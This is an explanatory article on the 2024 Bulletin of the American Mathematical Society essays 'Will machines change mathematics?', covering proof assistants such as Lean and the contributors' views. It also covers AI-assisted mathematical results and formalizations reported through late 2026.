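# "Will machines change mathematics?": the 2024 special issues of the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society

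## How the two issues came about and what they contain

"Will machines change mathematics?" is a collection of essays in the April and July 2024 issues of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* (volume 61, numbers 2 and 3). Most contributors are mathematicians, and a few are computer scientists, philosophers or social scientists. They wrote about programs that check proofs, programs that look for proofs, and how either might change a profession that has mostly found and checked proofs by hand.

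The *Bulletin* dates from 1891 and publishes expository articles, which explain current research to mathematicians in other specialties. Six guest editors assembled the two issues: Maia Fraser, who works in geometry and machine learning; the number theorists Andrew Granville, Michael Harris and Akshay Venkatesh; the philosopher Colin McLarty; and Emily Riehl, who works in category theory. Adem (2024), in *A note from the chief editor*, thanked Granville in particular for leading the project. The note appeared in Alejandro Adem's first issue as chief editor. Its discussion of AI begins with a system that researchers at Google DeepMind had just described in *Nature*. The system solves geometry problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high-school students.

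Adem used that system as a topical opening, but the collection was already under way when the *Nature* article appeared. The journal had received Eugenia Cheng's essay in August 2023 and Kevin Buzzard's in September, and Jeremy Avigad's was out as a preprint in November. The project goes back to something Venkatesh wrote in 2021.

### The Toronto symposium

Venkatesh's essay, which first circulated privately among colleagues, was a thought experiment about how the arrival of an imaginary theorem-proving machine, ℵ(0) or "Alephzero", would affect what mathematicians value. Venkatesh had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018, and the Fields Institute in Toronto honors medalists with a symposium. These meetings had always been about the medalist's own work, but according to Skuse, in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Venkatesh said "we have enough math talks"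 and proposed to spend the time on technology instead. The Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* lists the theme as "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research" and the dates as 17–19 October 2022. Skuse reports that the *Bulletin* commissioned its special issue following that meeting.

The best record of the discussion is *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (Harris, 2022), a newsletter by Harris, who helped organize the discussion. It includes comments from nine participants, all of whom later wrote for or edited the *Bulletin* issues. Some of the essays clearly began there. Geordie Williamson asked in a talk what the working mathematician can expect from deep learning (Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, *Geordie Williamson speaks at 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*), and Williamson's essay addresses nearly the same question. Avigad showed a slide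 quoting Thoreau's *Walden* and urged mathematicians to live their mathematical lives deliberately. Harris promised readers a whole essay on that advice, and Harris's *Bulletin* piece criticizes colleagues for failing to "live deliberately" while the wider society argues about AI.

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of mathematics, introduced a distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking that underlies much of the collection. A proof meets the Cartesian standard when a person can take it in and see why the theorem is true, and the Leibnizian standard when someone can check it line by line, with or without insight. Harris took from Ochigame's talk that as mathematics has grown more complex, the first standard has become looser and the second stricter. A machine could fully meet the Leibnizian standard without meeting the Cartesian one. Ochigame also divided the question of ℵ(0) into steps,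 as Fraser later recalled: whether the machine can verify existing proofs, find new ones that people easily understand, and find new ones that they do not.

The participants disagreed about how worried to be. Avigad described a "very optimistic" public stance, roughly that technology offers opportunities and people remain in charge, but the meeting had persuaded Avigad there were good reasons for concern. Harris thought the most immediate danger was the automation of teaching, since universities employ most mathematicians to teach.

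Contributors to the *Bulletin* issues overlapped with participants in the symposium, so the essays come from people who already took the subject seriously in 2022, not from a representative sample of the profession. Harris noted that number theory was "somewhat overrepresented" in Toronto. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noticed that applications had hardly come up and suggested inviting an applied mathematician next time.

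### Proof assistants, provers and language models

A *proof assistant*, or *interactive theorem prover*, is a program in which people or machines write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. Buzzard's *Where is mathematics going?* likens mathematics to a puzzle game on an infinite board, and the proof assistant to a program that encodes the rules. The first proof assistants appeared around 1970. The most important one here is Lean, which has a large shared library of formalized definitions and theorems called mathlib.

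*Formalization* means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language. Take a theorem that needs one line in English: the sum of two even integers is even. The usual proof is that if *a* is twice *m* and *b* is twice *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n*. In Lean, with mathlib loaded, it can look like this:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
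  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem: it introduces two integers, assumes that each is even, and puts the conclusion after the last single colon. In mathlib, "even" means that the number equals some integer added to itself, so the next two lines can name those integers *m* and *n*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the half of *a* + *b* and uses a built-in procedure called omega for the remaining arithmetic. If the author had typed *m* where *m* + *n* belongs, Lean would have rejected the proof. But Lean does not check whether the first line states the intended theorem, so somebody still has to read that line and decide whether it matches the English sentence.

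Formalizing a research proof takes far more work than this small example because the proof skips steps that readers can fill in but Lean cannot. Mathematicians have nevertheless formalized some famous results. Skuse lists the prime number theorem (2004), the four-color theorem (2005), the Feit–Thompson odd order theorem (2012) and the theorem that one can turn a sphere inside out without cutting or creasing it (2022).

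In all of those cases, people supplied the proof. Asterisk's *automating math* compares the assistant to a "verify" button and contrasts it with an *automated theorem prover*, a program that searches for the proof by itself. Such provers traditionally work in a simple logical language. Omega is a small, related tool that can settle one narrow class of arithmetic statements.

*Large language models*, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, work differently. They are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can write a proof in English, but predicting text doesn't guarantee that each step follows, and a single false step can ruin the whole argument. This makes it appealing to have a language model write proofs in Lean, which can then accept or reject them. Machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean is called *autoformalization*.

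### What the systems could do in 2022 and 2023

Davis's comment in Harris's newsletter also surveys the field as it stood a year before most of the essays. A group at Meta had a system that found Lean proofs for some olympiad problems, using a method similar to that of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Another system correctly translated about 25% of a set of high-school competition problems from English into Lean. A third, new that October, took a theorem and its proof in English, translated both, and tried to fill in the details. Davis warned readers to expect at most partial success from any of these systems, and said that a 20% success rate on a collection of elementary problems could count as impressive.

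Machine learning had done more for research mathematics in the humbler role of detecting patterns. The example that came up most was about knots. According to Skuse, in 2021 a team trained a neural network on nearly two million known knots and a million random ones to predict a number called the signature from each knot's other numerical properties. The network succeeded, and the researchers found that its predictions depended most on three properties: the slope, the volume and the injectivity radius. This led them to conjecture, and then prove, that twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius.

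The machine's output suggested a relation, and people stated the theorem and proved it. Granville saw this as the kind of work experimental mathematicians had done with computers for decades, and Davis agreed that machine learning was not yet a "game-changer". That seems fair on the evidence in 2022. None of the systems on Davis's list came close to ℵ(0), and the contributors who wrote about such a machine were extrapolating a long way.

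### The essays

The April issue has ten essays. Chambert-Loir (2024) announced nine of them on the Lean community's forum on 20 February 2024, in *Bulletin of the AMS issue*. The tenth, by Cheng, went online the same day.

Formal proof is the largest subject. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, presents proof assistants as the start of a new era in which people actually formalize mathematics, as logicians had long claimed was possible. Granville's *Proof in the time of machines* is about what mathematicians accept as a proof. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, both experienced Lean users, describe splitting a big proof into parts with exact specifications, so that someone can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Michael Shulman's *Strange new universes* is about using proof assistants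 to explore unfamiliar foundations of mathematics that take objects such as spaces as basic instead of building them out of sets.

Three of the April essays are more directly about AI. In *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, Buzzard (2024) surveys neural networks, theorem provers and language models, and asks whether computers will help people reason or one day reason on their own. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, Williamson (2024) writes from experience of using it. Davis's *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* is about how much everyday understanding even simple mathematical text relies on.

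The remaining three are about what the change would mean for mathematicians. Venkatesh's *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research* brings ℵ(0) into print, and Harris's *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* is the essay on living deliberately. *How machines can make mathematics more congressive* (Cheng, 2024) takes "congressive" from Cheng's own vocabulary, where it means roughly cooperative, in contrast to the usual competitive culture. The essay covers teaching, asking questions, collaboration, dissemination and research, and Cheng calls it an informed reflection, not a rigorous analysis.

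The July issue leans further toward philosophy and social science. In *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, DeDeo (2024) considers Venkatesh's machine and asks how automated proof would affect the way mathematicians make mistakes and judge what a theorem is really about. He had left Toronto intrigued by Venkatesh's rule of thumb, the "conservation of difficulty", under which a lemma is suspect if it lets you prove something you have not earned. DeDeo ends by imagining "glitching", a game-like hunt for uncanny consequences of one's own definitions.

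In *Proofs for a price*, Silvia De Toffoli (2024) starts from the temptation to settle for results that are very probably true and take far fewer resources than proofs. She replies that ordinary proofs are not certain either, because the people who check them make mistakes. Proof assistants could help when colleagues are too busy to check. Formalizing is hard work, though, and she sees better understanding as the main incentive to do it.

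In *Automated mathematics and the reconfiguration of proof and labor*, Ochigame (2024) discusses who does the work and who gets the credit. The July issue also includes *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, in which the machine learning researchers Bengio and Malkin (2024) ask what current AI lacks and whether the way mathematicians' brains work offers a clue.

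### Forecasts, descriptions and arguments about values

Williamson remarked after the Toronto symposium that the technology world likes to ask "what will happen?", whereas the symposium had kept returning to "what do we want to happen?" The essays answer both questions and also contain a good deal of reporting on what machines could do at the time. Most of the essays are not predictions, so they should not all be judged against later events, and their predictions, hopes and reports need different tests.

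Davis's essay contains a cautious forecast. Mathematicians rely on common sense when they read, and Davis suggests, in a passage Skuse quotes, that this could make it hard to build an AI that understands articles written by people. Later systems can provide direct evidence about this. But Davis gives a reason for difficulty and no date, so a machine that reads such articles well would show that its builders overcame the obstacle, and perhaps that it was smaller than Davis thought, though not that it never existed.

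Bengio and Malkin open by saying that AI is impressive, especially in its mastery of language, "but not so much in terms of mathematical reasoning". That may be out of date after what AI did in 2026, but whether it was true when they wrote it depends on the evidence that existed then. Davis's inventory supports them. The DeepMind geometry system, published six months before their essay, counts somewhat against them, though it covered only one branch of olympiad mathematics.

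The guest editors' own message is one of the arguments about values. Skuse, in *Mathematicians' New Best Friend?*, quotes it as a call to action: "It is for us to determine how our subject should develop." A University of Cambridge page quotes the collection's warning that a "mindless use of machines" might sweep away pure mathematicians' freedom to choose their research. Machines' success at proving theorems can't refute a preference for that freedom, but the arguments also rest on factual premises that could be false. Cheng wants technology to make mathematics more cooperative "without human mathematicians becoming redundant". Wanting more cooperation is a value judgment, but whether mathematicians become redundant depends on what the machines turn out to be able to do.

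## Kevin Buzzard on what machines could prove, and what they had proved by late 2026

Kevin Buzzard's *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* gives the collection's broadest account of what machines could prove in 2023. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mostly gave a survey rather than a forecast. Buzzard wrote that some people thought machines would one day prove deep conjectures by themselves and others were more skeptical, but that there was no evidence of it yet and the idea was "science fiction" for now.

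Buzzard was more willing to guess in his talks. In his 2022 talk *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, he said that computers would not soon be better than people at proving research-level theorems. The abstract of another talk, *Will computers prove theorems?*, is undated but mentions ChatGPT. In it, he guessed that even in ten years nobody would be able to type in the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get a correct proof.

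### What Buzzard saw in 2023

The essay rates the AI systems that could write code for proof assistants at the level of "a strong schoolchild or average first-year undergraduate". One of the test questions Buzzard put to language models writing in English illustrates that level. The models could recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, since it appears all over the internet. Euclid takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list.

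It is true that infinitely many primes end in 7, but proving it is much harder. According to Buzzard, a model asked for a proof would imitate Euclid by multiplying together the known primes ending in 7, multiplying the result by 10 and adding 7. The final number ends in 7, and the model would confidently assert that one of its prime factors does too. But if the list contains only 17, the number is 10 × 17 + 7 = 177 = 3 × 59, and neither factor ends in 7. The argument fails because primes ending in 3 and 9 can multiply to a number ending in 7, just as 3 × 9 = 27. Buzzard thought an undergraduate might make the same mistake, but he suspected that a model might also try this strategy on the claim that infinitely many *even* numbers end in 7.

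Buzzard saw two ways to keep false statements out of a proof. Better training might make them rarer, or the model could write in the language of a proof assistant, which would immediately flag any step that failed. OpenAI and Meta each already had a system that wrote formal proofs at olympiad level.

He left open whether natural-language systems, formal systems or a hybrid would succeed first, but he saw a practical problem with using formal systems. An olympiad problem might ask for the smallest number with some property. The examiners want an answer like 37, but "the smallest number with that property" is also logically correct, and it is hard to write a formal statement that rules this out without giving the answer away.

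Proof assistants turn mathematics into a game, and machines were already superhuman at chess and Go. Buzzard gave two reasons why that success would be hard to repeat in mathematics. The first is that an incomplete proof gets no partial score. When a program plays Go against itself, every game ends with a winner, and the program can learn to judge who is ahead partway through. A proof scores 0% until it is complete and 100% afterwards. It is unclear what "95% proved" would mean, and pure mathematicians may have no use for such a theorem.

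The other reason is that each step of a proof allows infinitely many moves. A Go board has 361 points, whereas thousands of lemmas may apply at a given step, many with several parameters to fill in. Even in the tiny Lean proof about sums of even integers, somebody had to supply *m* + *n* as half of the total, and could have tried any integer expression there.

Given these obstacles, Buzzard thought a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was "surely still at least a few years away". In his summary, though, he predicted that language models would one day play a role in research if they kept improving at the current rate.

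### Three other accounts of what was missing

Williamson's essay has a narrower subject: training one's own neural network to approximate a mathematical function. It sets aside large language models, which Williamson called the "elephant in the room" and thought would probably work well with proof assistants before long. Training a network this way works best when the input has many dimensions and small changes to it rarely change the output, as with photographs. Parity, meaning whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, is the opposite case because changing any digit changes the answer. A simple network trained on a tenth of the strings of length ten did not reliably get the rest right. Neural networks had succeeded in the intuitive parts of research, such as spotting patterns or guessing where a counterexample might lie. Adam Wagner's network built graphs edge by edge, learned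 from those that came closest to violating a conjectured inequality, and eventually found a counterexample with 19 vertices. Wagner had a numerical score for every attempt, which Buzzard said a proof lacks.

Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, examined a gap at the other end of the difficulty scale. At the end of 2022 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems that need everyday knowledge, such as that a person who gives away a coin no longer has it. In one informal test, ChatGPT was given a problem about five children arriving at a party and named the third as the fourth. In another experiment, a program had apparently learned to multiply when a problem contained "every" and to divide when it contained "each". Davis nevertheless doubted that such failures mattered much for finding formal proofs in pure mathematics. He pointed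 out that chess programs play very well without being able to discuss an article in a chess journal. He expected the limits to matter in applications and, with much less confidence, in reading articles written by people.

Bengio and Malkin drew on psychologists' distinction between system 1, which is fast intuition, and system 2, which is deliberate reasoning. They thought deep learning had mostly mastered system 1. A person can have many thoughts before saying anything, whereas every word a language model produced was part of its answer. They also wanted a machine that finds theorems worth proving, which requires a definition of "worth". They proposed defining it by compression. A good library of theorems is short to write down, yet many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. An ugly variant of a known theorem would have no worth, because it adds length without making anything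 else easier to prove. They admitted that nobody could compute this measure directly, and suggested substitutes that are easier to compute, such as how often later proofs use a theorem.

### The results from 2024 to 2026

Machines succeeded at the IMO first. In slides for a 2026 lecture, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Williamson lists a silver-medal performance by AlphaProof in 2024 and gold by several laboratories in 2025. *The AI Mathematician* (He, 2024) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, as a language model plus Lean, which makes it one of Buzzard's hybrids. People translated the contest problems into Lean for it. In 2025 the leading models solved five of the six problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gold-medal systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language,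 and people graded them. Machines reached gold less than two years after Buzzard submitted his essay, so the estimate of "at least a few years" was somewhat too cautious. By February 2025 Buzzard had already attached a note calling the essay "now rather out of date".

**The unit distance conjecture, May 2026.** If *n* points are placed in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*. Shrinking the grid until points that were 5 apart are 1 apart raises the total to about 6*n*, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so each point away from the edge has 12 partners instead of 4. In 1946 Paul Erdős refined this idea to get growth slightly faster than linear, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

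On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many *n*, its construction gives at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The square grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries.

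OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. The company's staff had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

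**The Jacobian conjecture, July 2026.** A polynomial map takes a point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point, and if the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible on a small enough region around any point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its current form, said that a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

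```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

A reader can check that three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. For the second point, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* = −1/2 and 4 + 3*xy* = −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The reader also has to check that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which takes nine derivatives and some careful algebra, or a few seconds with a computer algebra system.

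Finding such a map is much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on the blog What's new, Terence Tao noted that the determinant could have had degree 18, so 1,329 of its coefficients had to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the map.

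Tao also reworked the example into a form people can follow. It multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which was the original, so the operation is three-to-one overall. But someone who already knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can identify the factor, provided that root isn't also a root of the quadratic, so the operation is locally reversible. Surprisingly, after suitable restrictions, the space of such pairs of factors is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

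Verification took very little time. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, and a Lean version appeared the same day. Gao (2026) later built on other mathematicians' explanation of the example to construct further maps in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, with Claude Fable 5 assisting in the proofs. The two-dimensional case is still open.

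The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI gave a proof that a fluid starting at rest and driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort used up to 10,000 agents at once, 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI had aimed the system at all six unsolved Millennium problems.

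Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the paper acknowledges that people and models worked together. (A dispute over credit began the same day.) OpenAI then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean with its model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

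Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but not that the official question was the right one. Scientific American points out that many experts picture the problem without an outside force, and the method depends on that force. The problem is solved as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but the version without the force may need a different idea.

### How the systems got past the two obstacles

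The laboratories have disclosed much less about how they trained these systems than about what the systems proved, so any answer is partial. The fullest account of a search concerns a different result. An Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum proportion of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

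The first 650 ideas all failed. A second attempt used about 60 subagents (copies of the model with separate tasks) for a day and a half. Anthropic explains in a footnote that two developed the key ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, and 30 tried to find new ideas but could not. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The agents also ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros.

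This account describes no way to score a partial proof. The system seems to have managed without one because it could discard bad ideas early. A conjectured inequality can be rejected if it fails on known zeros, and a subagent acting as referee can find the gap in an argument before others build on it. Training may also have made the lack of partial scores less of a problem. Bengio and Malkin mention a method in which provers learn from easy theorems before harder ones. Provers succeed on easy theorems often enough to learn even from an all-or-nothing score. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic relied on this method for their 2026 models is not public.

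A language model proposes steps that look plausible given its training data, so it doesn't have to go through the infinitely many moves. Williamson had already credited deep learning with this intuition in 2023, as had Bengio and Malkin. The biggest change has been in how long a system can keep going. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can try all known methods and continue "in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in the same article that the unit distance model invented nothing "fundamentally new".

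That is less of a limitation than it sounds. In his slides for *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard had said that ChatGPT could not prove the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem, because it wasn't smart enough to put together ideas from around the internet. Claude got its result on the zeros by combining several published lines of work. The conjecture Buzzard named was on OpenAI's September list and remained unproved, but his reason no longer applies to the best systems.

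Buzzard's open question about formal and natural language has a mixed answer. The hybrid won silver and systems writing ordinary prose won gold. In the 2026 cases whose order of work is public, Lean mostly came in after the discovery, as a final check, and less as the running source of feedback that Buzzard had in mind. (OpenAI has not said whether its agents also used Lean during the 88 hours on Navier–Stokes.)

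Davis's doubt about the relevance of common sense to pure mathematics has held up well. His more tentative conjecture about reading articles looks weaker, since Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether its result was new and built its proof on existing research. Williamson's advice still applies to someone training a small network on a table of data, but he limited his thesis that deep learning mainly helps with intuition to "applications so far", and the applications now include complete proofs. He had also dreamed of an easy tool for finding counterexamples, because he had lost many days to statements that turned out to be false. In the unit distance and Jacobian results, machines found counterexamples to statements that were widely believed.

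Bengio and Malkin were right, I think the record shows, about deliberation.

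## Jeremy Avigad and Andrew Granville on checking proofs by machine

Two of the April essays discuss what a computer's check adds when mathematicians decide whether to believe a machine-produced proof. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, was enthusiastic about proof assistants, mostly for reasons other than certainty. Andrew Granville doubted that a formal proof would be more objective than an ordinary one, and he did not want mathematicians to lose what they gain from reading each other's work.

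### Avigad's eighteen uses

*Mathematics and the formal turn* stays close to things people were already doing in 2023. It has eighteen short sections, each on one use of proof assistants or related software, which fall roughly into six groups:

| Purpose | Uses on Avigad's list |
|---|---|
| Checking | verifying theorems, correcting mistakes, making computations trustworthy |
| Insight | understanding a proof better, designing better concepts |
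| Libraries | building them, searching them, reorganizing proofs, reorganizing whole libraries, keeping up with the literature |
| Collaboration | communicating, working in teams, managing complexity |
| Teaching | giving students feedback, opening mathematics to more people |
| AI | using automated provers, using machine learning, combining the two |

Checking helps most when people doubt the proof. Thomas Hales formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, because journal referees had struggled with its heavy use of computation. His team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Checking was quicker for Thomas Bloom's proof that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers has finitely many members whose reciprocals add up to exactly 1, as in 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Bloom and Bhavik Mehta verified it in Lean while the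 paper was still under review.

A formal library is also easier to revise than journal papers. If someone proves a theorem under weaker assumptions, the software can flag every later theorem that no longer needs the stronger ones, which nobody would do by hand for fifty years of papers. Students using a proof assistant see immediately whether a step works, whereas homework comes back a week later, after the class has moved on.

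Avigad called formalization "a pain in the neck" and wrote that "most cutting-edge mathematics is, at present, out of reach". He hoped to combine it with machine learning, so that a language model might draft the outline of a formal proof and leave an automated prover to fill in the steps. He named autoformalization and learning mathematics through independent exploration as two goals for such systems.

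### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Avigad's main example is the formalization of a theorem from Peter Scholze's joint work with Dustin Clausen. Scholze, a Fields medalist, was not quite sure of the theorem, and in December 2020 he used Buzzard's blog, Xena, to challenge Lean users to formalize it. The theorem is part of the foundation for Scholze and Clausen's attempt to treat analysis with the tools of algebra. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the project, had told Scholze that a public statement of its importance would help. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Commelin feared spending two years on it only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it.

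Within six months the team had verified the entire part of the argument that had worried Scholze. They finished the rest on 14 July 2022.

Scholze said that he had also learned some mathematics. His proof relied on an object called a Breen–Deligne resolution. Nobody could write this object down explicitly, and its existence depends on stable homotopy theory, a difficult and fairly distant subject. The team listed the properties that the proof needed and worked from the list instead of formalizing the object. Commelin then noticed that a much simpler object, which one can write down, has all of those properties, so the proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory.

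The other, more basic lesson was why Scholze's argument worked, which he had not understood. To prove a standard lemma, the team had to formalize a lot of convex geometry, and this made him realize that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

Commelin's discovery illustrates how the exact specifications that he and Adam Topaz recommend in their *Bulletin* essay let anyone replace one part of a proof without disturbing the rest. The project's website showed the theorem as a graph of such parts, colored to show which were finished and which were ready for someone to take on. According to slides by Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), the team completed the work without fully understanding the proof, and Commelin said he could see only two steps ahead.

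Avigad conceded that the insight could be put down to time rather than to Lean, since anybody who spends long enough with a piece of mathematics will understand it better. He answered that formalization forces people to spend that time. The concession matters more now that a machine can do the formalizing, because people may no longer have to spend that time themselves.

### What Granville thought a check leaves out

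Granville (2023) begins *Proof in the Time of Machines* with how mathematicians come to accept a proof. For a sophisticated result, experts have to see that the overall strategy makes sense, and a specialist in each technique has to approve the part that uses it. These readers skip what looks standard and concentrate on the few places where something new happens, largely because they want to use the new ideas in their own research. Readers have missed some famous mistakes, but most gaps are easy to repair, so an error in a detail seldom invalidates a theorem.

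A formal check involves no such reading. Granville compares the check to a child who keeps asking "Why?" until nothing is left to ask, and who may by then have forgotten the original question. A mathematician who receives only the program's verdict is like a child told, "Because I told you so". Someone who understands a proof can adapt it to another problem, which the verdict alone does not allow.

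Granville did not trust computers to be free of error, either. Commercial software has about one bug per hundred lines. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely revealed that Pentium chips divided certain numbers wrongly, a fault the manufacturer had known about and kept quiet. He also thought formal proofs were fragile, since one error puts everything built on it in doubt.

To address these worries, he proposes that programs accept ordinary mathematical language and present proofs that people can read. Different software on different chips should check every purported proof that a computer produces. Proofs should explain their theorems, even if that makes them longer, and be robust to small flaws. Ideally, a program could offer several proofs of the same theorem.

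The objection about objectivity is more fundamental, because a checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the chosen axioms, and mathematicians can choose others. Michael Shulman treats this freedom as an opportunity in his essay. In foundations that take spaces as basic, habits learned from sets may mislead a mathematician, but a proof assistant will still apply the unfamiliar rules exactly. For most theorems the choice of axioms causes no dispute, so Granville's argument about objectivity seems weaker than his point about understanding. Community review also has limits. According to one of his footnotes, a dozen referees spent four years on the Kepler proof and would say only that they were 99% confident.

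### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Buzzard had £1 million and five years to formalize a modern version of the proof in Lean, but had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. On 4 September 2026 he reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic had formalized a proof before him.

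One of the company's internal models had formalized a complete proof in 11 days. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and runs to 13.4 million lines, whereas Lean users had expected something over a million. The new code covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, which is enough because another team had already formalized the theorem for the "regular" primes, where an older argument works. These include every odd prime below 37. Buzzard compiled the code himself on a 96-core machine, and it took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib.

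He was delighted, but he said that mathematicians had learned essentially nothing from the result about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was true. He was impressed instead that a machine could formalize thousands of pages of published research. It might next formalize recent papers, including some in his field whose proofs he suspects are incomplete.

The situation Avigad described as holding "at present" soon changed. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. In his introduction to the post, Buzzard said he suspected he would not have believed this in 2024.

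The other benefits on Avigad's list have not come as easily. In October 2026 he wrote a joint post with six colleagues, among them Buzzard, Commelin and Topaz. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it, and they expect little lasting value from the Fermat code. They had seen this happen before. In February the company Math, Inc. produced AI formalizations of results on sphere packing in higher dimensions, and the people already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. (They still used plenty of AI help to write their own.)

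This fits the 2023 essay better than it may appear to. Scholze and Commelin learned something because people spent months working through the proof. When a model does that work in 11 days, it checks the theorem without anyone having to rethink anything.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had a proof of Fermat's theorem that they understood before the machine formalized it, but they had no such proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample with Claude, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, made with the same system. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

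The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends naturally to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean the primes stay close to their expected distribution. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

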